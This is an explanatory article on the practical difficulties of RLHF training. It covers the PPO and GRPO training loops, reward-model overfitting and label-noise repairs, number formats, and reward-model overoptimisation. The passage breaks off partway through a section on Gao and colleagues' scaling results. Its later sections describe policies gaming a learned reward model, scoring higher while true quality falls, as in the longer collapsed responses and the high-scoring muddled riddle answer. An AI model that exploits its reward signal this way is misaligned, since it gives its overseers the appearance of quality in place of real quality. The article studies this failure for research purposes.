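# Practical difficulties of RLHF training: reward-model overfitting, memory and compute demands, and numerical instability

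## What happens in one step of an RLHF run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Pretraining on large amounts of text makes the model fluent, though fluent answers aren't necessarily useful. Nobody has a formula for usefulness, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and RLHF turns these comparisons into a training signal.

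OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and described the result, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model). OpenAI's paid raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The InstructGPT run is a good worked example because OpenAI published most of its settings.

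### From demonstrations to a reward model

An RLHF run has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people wrote to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT. In the second, a separate reward model learns to predict how raters rank candidate answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. The third stage, reinforcement learning, uses no human labels because the reward model replaces the raters. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts in this stage.

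A reward model is a language model with its final layer swapped. The original layer outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the replacement outputs one number, the score of the whole response. To train that number on comparisons, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It ties the chance that one response wins to the difference between two scores:

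$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w) - r_\psi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. $r_\psi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, with $\psi$ for its weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$) over the dataset $D$ of comparisons:

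$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w) - r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. If the scores are tied, the loss is 0.69.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. A response with a score of 1.2 should beat a response to the same prompt with a score of 0 about 77% of the time.

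InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the raters who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group of raters with 69.6%. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models did roughly as well as another human rater would, at least on responses like those in the training data.

### Generating and scoring

Reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm InstructGPT used) involves four models. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, set them up as follows.

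| Model | Starts as | Changes during the run? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | the fine-tuned model | yes | writes the responses |
| Reference model | the same fine-tuned model | no | shows how far the policy has moved |
| Reward model | the model trained on comparisons | no | gives each response one score |
| Critic (value model) | a copy of the reward model | yes | predicts, at each token, the reward still to come |

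All four are language models, and holding them in memory together is one of the main costs of the method.

A step begins with a batch of prompts, 512 in the InstructGPT run. The policy writes a response to each prompt, called a rollout, often using fast inference software that is separate from the training code. The system stores the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave each token in each rollout, because the update uses these values later.

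The reward model then reads each finished response and returns its score. The reference model reads the same response too, and reports how probable it would have found each token. The KL penalty comes from comparing the two sets of probabilities:

$$R(x,y) = r_\psi(x,y) - \beta\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_T), \qquad u_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

Here $R$ is the penalised reward and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a response $T$ tokens long. Its log-ratio is $u_t$, and its context $c_t$ is the prompt $x$ followed by the earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. The sum of log-ratios, averaged over responses sampled from the policy, is the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one distribution is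 from another. The sum can be negative for a single response, but its average can't be.

Suppose the reward model scores a response 1.2, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the log-ratios add up to 4. This means the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to write this exact response. The penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the final reward is 1.0. InstructGPT used a smaller $\beta$ of 0.02. In *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range.

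According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. In practice, PPO code applies the penalty to each token based on that token's log-ratio, and adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

### Turning one score into credit for each token

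A single number at the end of a 300-token response is a poor guide to which tokens deserved it. The critic helps here. At every position it predicts the reward still to come, and training compares that prediction with what actually followed. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. PPO usually computes it by generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

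The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and $V_\phi(s_t)$ is the prediction there by the critic, whose weights are $\phi$. The reward at token $t$ is $r_t$, which includes that token's share of the penalty. The prediction after the last token is zero. The critic's prediction error at token $t$, $\delta_t$, is the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old one. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. OpenAI applied no discount for InstructGPT ($\gamma = 1$).

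The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is just the temporal-difference error at the current token, which has little noise but inherits every error in the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the total reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction, which is unbiased but noisy. Lambert lists 0.95 as typical. Continuing the example with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, if the critic predicted 0 at the first token and the penalised reward came to 1.0, that token's advantage is 1.

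### Updating the policy and the critic

The policy should now make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. The danger is doing too much of it on the strength of one batch. PPO limits this with the clipped objective that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

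$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the response, and its probabilities are the stored ones. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and changes as the weights change. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Training maximises the whole expression. With a clip range $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of 1, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the token contributes 1.2.

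The minimum makes the rule one-sided, which is easier to see with all four cases next to each other:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Counts as | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push upwards |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | push upwards continues |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push downwards |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | push downwards continues |

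Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, but a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still contributes in full. Clipping does not cap the ratio itself. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can still push a token's ratio past 1.2.

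The ratio starts at 1 because the policy has only just written the responses. It then changes because training splits the batch into minibatches and updates the weights after each one. OpenAI divided each batch of 512 into eight minibatches of 64, so the policy had already changed seven times by the eighth minibatch. Some runs also go over the same batch several times. Lambert notes that with a single pass and no minibatches, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never happens. That holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding on real hardware can move the ratio away from 1.

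Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, where the simulator supplied the reward. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, the best KL-penalty variant averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence of how large the benefit is for a language model. The concern that unrestricted updates can make a policy worse still applies, and OpenAI also used 0.2 for InstructGPT.

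The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. The clip measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, which changes at every step, while the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. The policy can therefore stay within the clip's limits at every step and still end up very far from where it began.

The critic trains on the same batch, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$ and an estimate of the reward that followed. The run then discards the responses, uses the updated policy as the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and moves on to the next batch of prompts. InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts amount to about 500 such steps. OpenAI also mixed pretraining updates into these steps because PPO alone had made the model worse on several public benchmarks.

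### GRPO: the same loop without a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), arguing that a critic is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train accurately at every token when the only real score arrives at the end. GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The advantage of response $i$ is $(R_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group, and every token in the response gets that same value. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. If all four get the same reward, the group provides no learning signal from the rewards, and code without a safeguard divides by zero. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective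 but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term in the loss. It saves memory but requires more generation. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question, and Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that GRPO runs often draw far more samples per prompt than PPO runs.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation are different failures

Reward-model overfitting happens before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model keeps fitting its training comparisons better while its predictions on unseen comparisons get worse. A held-out set of comparisons is enough to detect this. OpenAI used one to find that training the InstructGPT reward model for more than one pass through the data made its validation loss clearly worse.

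Overoptimisation happens during reinforcement learning, while the reward model is fixed. The policy keeps raising its score while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with plain PPO against a learned reward model. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward curve showed no sign of a problem, but higher rewards did not mean better responses when people or GPT-4 judged them. The collapsed policy wrote longer responses and assigned higher probability to their tokens.

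Some writers unhelpfully call overoptimisation "overfitting to the reward model". A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still be overoptimised, because those comparisons come from the same source as its training data, while the policy can move towards responses that no rater compared. Stopping reward-model training earlier reduces overfitting but doesn't keep the policy near text like the reward model's training data.

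### Learned and verifiable rewards

Many recent runs have no reward model. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can check the response and return the reward. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The reward is 1 if the response's answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training uses GRPO with the usual clipped objective and KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also pairs GRPO with a rule-based checker but omits the KL penalty. That makes some sense, since the penalty was originally meant to discourage responses that a learned reward model couldn't score reliably. Omitting it also removes the need to keep a reference model in memory.

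The rest of the loop stays the same. The policy still generates rollouts, the trainer still computes ratios against stored probabilities, and a rounding error in those ratios does the same kind of damage whatever produced the reward. Engineering results on memory, speed and numerical stability therefore apply reasonably well to RLHF, but they need some care because runs on reasoning tasks tend to have longer responses. Results about reward quality apply much less. A checker isn't trained on comparisons, so it can't overfit them. It can still reward the wrong thing, such as a correct final answer after faulty reasoning, but it won't give meaningless scores to unfamiliar prose the way a learned model can.

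Learned reward models and rule-based rewards aren't always separate. DeepSeek's GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model trained on judgements from a rule that checked answers.

Open-source tools give a hint about the current balance between learned reward models and verifiable rewards. Lambert, whose lecture cites work from 2026, describes the training library veRL as very popular "in the RLVR era" and says that OpenRLHF, which started out for RLHF, has become popular for verifiable rewards as well. The same lecture still teaches PPO with four models, one of which is a reward model. Tone and helpfulness can't be checked against a correct answer, so they probably still require some learned judgement. This evidence is a weak guide to what any particular laboratory runs on its largest models in 2026, where the mix could be quite different.

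### Number formats and mixture-of-experts models

The rounding comes from how computers store numbers. A floating-point number has one sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. The exponent sets the scale as a power of two, so more exponent bits give a wider range, which allows larger numbers before they overflow to infinity and smaller ones before they round to zero. The mantissa holds the digits, so more mantissa bits give more precision, meaning finer steps between neighbouring numbers.

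| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 and FP16 take up the same amount of memory, but they differ in range and precision. BF16 has the full range of FP32 with less precision. FP16 has steps eight times finer than BF16's, but it rounds anything much below 0.00000006 to zero, which can wipe out small gradients.

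Numerical precision matters in reinforcement learning because the updates are small. DeepSeek trained its policy with a learning rate of 0.000001, and with common optimisers a weight moves by roughly that much per update. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart and neighbouring FP16 numbers about 0.000015 apart, so in either format rounding leaves the weight unchanged. OpenAI ran InstructGPT in FP16 but kept master copies of the weights in FP32, where such updates can add up.

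A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model have very many parameters without using all of them on every token. Because the router either uses an expert or skips it entirely, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change the token's probability by much more than the rounding alone would.

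## Reward models that get worse after one pass through the data

Engineers usually train a neural network for several epochs, or complete passes through the data. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model for only one because further epochs made its validation loss worse. Training was far less sensitive to the learning rate. Changing it by up to 50% gave similar results, according to the appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

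OpenAI used 33,207 prompts for training and 17,887 for validation. It kept all of each customer's prompts in the same set, so the validation loss measured how well the model handled requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

Repeated answers can do the same damage within a single epoch. OpenAI's raters ranked up to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine breaks down into 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass was enough to overfit the model. OpenAI's explanation was that each answer in a group of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it up to eight times in one nominal epoch. OpenAI then put every pair from a prompt into the same gradient update and averaged their losses, and it reports much better validation accuracy and loss. The change also saved computation, because the model reads each answer once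 instead of once per pair. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that averaging also keeps prompts with more answers from dominating the loss. Without it, a nine-answer prompt would count six times as much as a four-answer one, because it contributes six times as many pairs.

A rising validation loss isn't always a reason to stop training. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning also overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but OpenAI trained for 16 epochs because longer training improved human ratings. The loss deserves more attention in a reward model. It depends on the size of the gap between two scores as well as on which answer scores higher, so it can rise while accuracy holds steady if the gaps grow far too large. Reinforcement learning then uses those inflated scores as rewards.

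### A three-armed bandit that overfits

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced the effect in a problem small enough to solve by hand. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which each of a few options (arms) gives some reward. Each arm stands for a response, and the reward model is a table with one adjustable number per arm.

Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer arm 1 to either of the others with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times but arms 1 and 3 only once.

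The well-covered pair causes no trouble. Arm 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and if $d$ is the gap between the two learned rewards, the total loss and its slope are

$$\ell_{12}(d) = -731 \log \sigma(d) - 269 \log \sigma(-d), \qquad \ell_{12}'(d) = 1000\,\sigma(d) - 731$$

The slope is zero where $\sigma(d) = 0.731$, which gives $d = 1$, the true gap. The 269 losses keep the gap from growing further, because a larger gap would increase the penalty on each of them.

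The pair with a single comparison has nothing to hold its gap down. If arm 1 won, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell_{13}(d) = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad \ell_{13}'(d) = -\sigma(-d)$$

This slope is negative for every finite $d$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap goes to plus infinity. Arm 3 appears in no other comparison, so its score can fall without limit and without affecting the fit to arms 1 and 2. If arm 3 had won, the loss would keep falling as the gap went to minus infinity. Arm 3 wins a single comparison with probability $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$, and the fitted table then ranks it above the best arm.

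The model does badly on fresh comparisons of arms 1 and 3 whichever arm won, as the expected losses show:

| Size of learned gap | Loss on the one training comparison | Expected loss on fresh comparisons if arm 1 won in training | Expected loss on fresh comparisons if arm 3 won in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.35 | 3.66 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.69 | 7.31 |

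When arm 1 won, a gap of 1 is right, and training beyond that makes the predictions overconfident but leaves the ranking correct. When arm 3 won, the ranking is also wrong, and a policy trained on these scores would end up choosing an arm with a true reward of 0.

The figure of 0.27 assumes that the dataset contains exactly one comparison of arms 1 and 3. In the general theorem, Zhu and colleagues treat the number of these comparisons as random. Each of $n$ comparisons is of this rare pair with probability $1/n$, and for large $n$ the chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36. Multiplying by the chance that arm 3 wins gives a failure probability of at least 0.09. With many rarely compared arms, the probability that at least one of them causes a failure approaches 1.

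The bandit example also suggests why stopping early helps. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each arm's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose arm 3 won its only comparison. Arm 1 then has a net count of 461, arm 3 has 1 and arm 2 has −462. Arm 1 still correctly ranks first, because arm 3's single lucky win has not yet produced a large score.

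### Smoothing the labels during training

Stopping early leaves the well-covered pairs underfitted, since one step rarely brings their gaps to the right size. Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) is an attempt to keep training without the runaway gaps. It changes the labels as well as the model. Every comparison $i$ between responses $a_i$ and $a_i'$ starts with a hard label $y_i$, which is 1 if $a_i$ won and 0 if it lost. Each epoch then has two updates:

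$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t;\, y_t)$$

$$y_{i,t+1} = (1-\beta)\, y_{i,t} + \beta\, \sigma\big(r_{\theta_{t+1}}(a_i) - r_{\theta_{t+1}}(a_i')\big)$$

Training first updates the reward model's weights $\theta$ to fit the current labels, with step size $\alpha$. It then moves each label a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the probability that the updated model predicts. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

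Suppose $\beta = 0.7$ and $a_i$ won the comparison. If the model gives $a_i$ a 60% chance of winning after the first epoch, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss for this label is smallest when the reward gap is $\log(0.72/0.28) \approx 0.94$, so training no longer pushes the gap towards infinity.

In the bandit, the two step sizes affect common and rare pairs differently. A pair with many comparisons gets a strong gradient, so its reward gap reaches the right size before its labels have changed much. A rare pair gets a weak gradient, so its gap stays near zero while its label drifts towards 0.5, and the table ends up with roughly equal rewards for the two arms.

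The method only works if training stops in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, its only stationary point is one where every arm is assigned the same reward. They also designed a variant whose stationary points include the true rewards, but it overfitted in preliminary experiments and did worse than the original.

The first tests of IDS used bandits with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons. Ordinary training overfitted, and so did a cautious variant that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each arm's score. With IDS, the test loss fell until it converged. Each plot comes from a single random seed.

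The neural-network experiments used a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Labels drawn at random from the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth, replaced the human labels. The experiments trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under iterative data smoothing (IDS) kept falling. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, ordinary training lost little accuracy, so the one-epoch limit depends on the data.

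Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to restore the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of every epoch, which weakens the neural result. Doing that would keep most curves from rising, with or without smoothed labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the steady decline came from the smoothing.

### How far a table explains a network

The bandit understates the problem in one respect, because raters in a real project seldom judge the same two answers a thousand times. Most of InstructGPT's pairs probably received one judgement each, which puts nearly all of them in arm 3's position. A table fitted to such data would push almost every gap towards infinity. A reward model avoids this in its first epoch because the same weights score every response, so a change that widens one gap shifts many others. A network therefore depends on how well the data covers *similar* responses,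 which a count of comparisons doesn't measure.

Another difficulty is that the effect is small. In the thousand-to-one dataset, a gap of 10 in the wrong direction raises the average loss on fresh comparisons, drawn in the same proportions, by less than 0.01. Larger gaps would raise the loss more, but gradient descent reaches them ever more slowly because the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. A reward model's validation loss therefore rises visibly only if the model gets a great many comparisons that have little data wrong at the same time.

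The early-stopping result also applies only loosely to OpenAI's training. It describes one gradient step, whereas OpenAI's single epoch took about 519 steps at 64 prompts per batch. OpenAI attributes the overfitting on shuffled pairs to memorising particular texts, which has no counterpart in the table. In the bandit, more comparisons of an arm always help because each one is a fresh judgement, but OpenAI's shuffled pairs repeated the same answers several times with little new information.

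Zhu and colleagues' neural experiment can't show how much of this matters, because its labels contain exactly the kind of random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Human errors may be systematic, and they accept that this bias could contribute too. One prediction from the bandit can be tested on data with human labels, namely that fitting correct labels too closely should worsen the loss but not the ranking, while fitting wrong labels should worsen both.

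### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for wrong labels in HH, where Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result across the ten models. They call this average the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training data, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher in those comparisons, even after training on the opposite label.

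To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest comparisons, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. One pair near zero contained two almost identically worded clarifying questions about a running routine, and it's hard to see a good reason for any rater to prefer one over the other.

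They then split the training data into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each part alone:

| Part of the training data | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Weakest 20% | worse than guessing (below 50%) |
| Next 20% | about 50% |
| Remaining 60% | clearly better than guessing |

Training on the strongest tenth of the pairs didn't produce the best model. The training loss quickly fell almost to zero while the validation loss rose, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned surface patterns that happened to separate these easy pairs.

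They tried three repairs. Label flipping swaps the winner and the loser in the comparisons with the weakest preferences. It turned the weakest 20% into useful training data. Label smoothing replaces the hard label 1 with something like 0.9:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-q)\log\sigma(d) - q\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is the score gap and $q$ is the amount of smoothing. The loss is lowest at $d = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$, about 2.2 for $q = 0.1$, so smoothing also gives every comparison a finite best gap. IDS does this too, with labels that depend on the model's own predictions. Smoothing helped on the strongest tenth of pairs and on the probable errors, but had almost no effect on the ambiguous pairs.

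The adaptive margin demands a wider gap where the preference is stronger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

The margin $m$ is the preference strength of the pair. With a margin of 2, a gap of 2 still gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie without a margin. (The published formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so this is presumably a misprint.) Margins improved accuracy on almost every kind of data, but they don't limit the gaps, and the model still trains on any wrong labels.

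The full training runs support this. On the original validation set, both ordinary training and training with a margin alone peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. With roughly 153,000 training comparisons and 32 per batch, one epoch takes about 4,800 steps, so the peak came near the end of the first pass. Flipping or smoothing the suspect labels kept accuracy stable on all three validation sets that Wang and colleagues used: the original, GPT-4's relabelled version, and the subset on which the two agreed. When they trained on the strongest preferences and left out the probable errors, accuracy on held-out data did not fall with longer training, which is consistent with the bandit prediction about ranking.

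The original validation set was misleading about which model was best. On it, ordinary training and the margin method reached higher accuracy than the methods that corrected the labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fitting the noise. The validation labels came from the same raters as the training labels and presumably contain the same kinds of mistake, so validation accuracy can't reveal when a model has learned them.

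Correcting labels by vote has risks. All ten models learned from the same data, so they may share a bias and overturn a correct label. Even among the 500 weakest validation comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the original label about one time in six, and flipping those labels would create new errors. The method also requires training ten reward models before the final one. Wang and colleagues still trained their final reward models for a single epoch.

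### Larger sets, cleaner sets and newer models

Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, and Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained for two epochs rather than one. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Duan and colleagues trained for only one epoch when they updated every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model. With fewer trainable weights, a model may have less room to memorise, which would make a second pass safer, but neither paper set out to test that. Two papers are too few to establish what is standard in 2026, let alone what large laboratories do.

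Duan and colleagues changed the last layer of the reward model. An ordinary reward model turns a response into a long list of features and adds them up with fixed weights. Theirs, called BNRM, draws the features and the weights from probability distributions and doesn't allow either to be negative. The training objective, which they maximise, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big] - \eta\, \text{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \eta\, \text{KL}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big), \qquad r = z^\top \Phi$$

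where $z$ is the list of features, $\Phi$ the weights and $\eta$ the strength of the regularisation. The scores $r_w$ and $r_l$ belong to the preferred and the rejected response. The KL terms measure how far the learned distributions $q$ have moved from starting assumptions $p$ that favour values near zero, and have nothing to do with the reference model. A feature that helps with only a few training comparisons tends to cost more in these terms than it gains in fit, so training pushes it towards zero.

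They compared BNRM with older methods on two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B, using 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from a public collection. Each figure is the percentage of held-out comparisons from the same collection that a reward model ranked correctly.

| Method | Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
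| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 68.8 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| Margin | 69.6 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.8 |

Ten times as much data raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.3 points on the older model and 2.1 on the newer one. Switching to the newer model gained 5.7 points without extra data. With the larger dataset, BNRM's advantage over ordinary training shrank slightly, from 5.4 points to 4.9 on the older model and from 2.7 to 2.2 on the newer one. These are final accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether the validation loss still rises after one pass, but regularisation clearly still helped with ten times the data. The bandit gives a reason to expect this. More data cures overfitting if it adds judgements where there were few, but new prompts also bring new responses that have few judgements.

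Label smoothing did little here, and it made accuracy slightly worse on the older model. Wang and colleagues had warned that their label repairs help only if engineers can accurately identify the noisy labels, which may explain this. BNRM wasn't always ahead. With the newer model and 400,000 comparisons, GRM-SFT, a competing method that also trains the reward model to generate text, scored 78.9.

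BNRM's gains were largest when data was scarce or mislabeled. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, it did as well with 1,000 training comparisons as ordinary training did with 20,000. When Duan and colleagues corrupted 40% of the training labels, it beat ordinary training by up to 16.7% and did about as well as ordinary training did with 10% to 20% corrupted.

Cleaner data also helps ordinary training. Xue trained reward models on HH and on a cleaned version of it. With Llama 3 8B, ordinary training reached 61.4% on the original and 64.3% on the cleaned version. Part of that difference may come from cleaner test labels, which are easier to predict, rather than from better training.

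Xue's own method raised the cleaned figure to 75.5%. It puts an instruction before each prompt and answer telling the model to judge quality. It also averages the score over six such instructions and over twelve random settings of dropout. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random, here only in the small final part that produces the score. The instruction alone brought accuracy to 73.0%, so most of the gain probably came from making the task easier to learn rather than from curbing overfitting. The averaging mainly made results steadier, and together the changes cut the standard deviation from 2.1 to 0.7. Twelve dropout settings add about 7% to the time to score a response, while six instructions multiply the computation by six.

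BNRM has much less room to improve a strong model trained on carefully selected data. Duan and colleagues applied it to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model, and trained for one epoch on a higher-quality preference set. The RewardBench score rose from 93.1 to 93.6. Some of that half point could come from the extra epoch of training rather than from BNRM, since 93.1 is the original model's score.

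## Policies that raise the learned reward while true quality falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would require new judgements at every stage of a run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model instead of human raters.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as their gold reward model and treated its score as the truth. They had a policy with 1.2 billion parameters generate pairs of responses to the same prompts. In each pair, they labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had no random noise. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10,000 for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

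They then optimised the policy against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty except in one experiment. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, and its distance from the original policy depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by the same measure was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, and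 the trend only becomes clear in averages over many questions.

The gold model also ranked the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not the gold model's errors in predicting what people want.

### Where the two curves peak

On average, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method, with $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the original policy:

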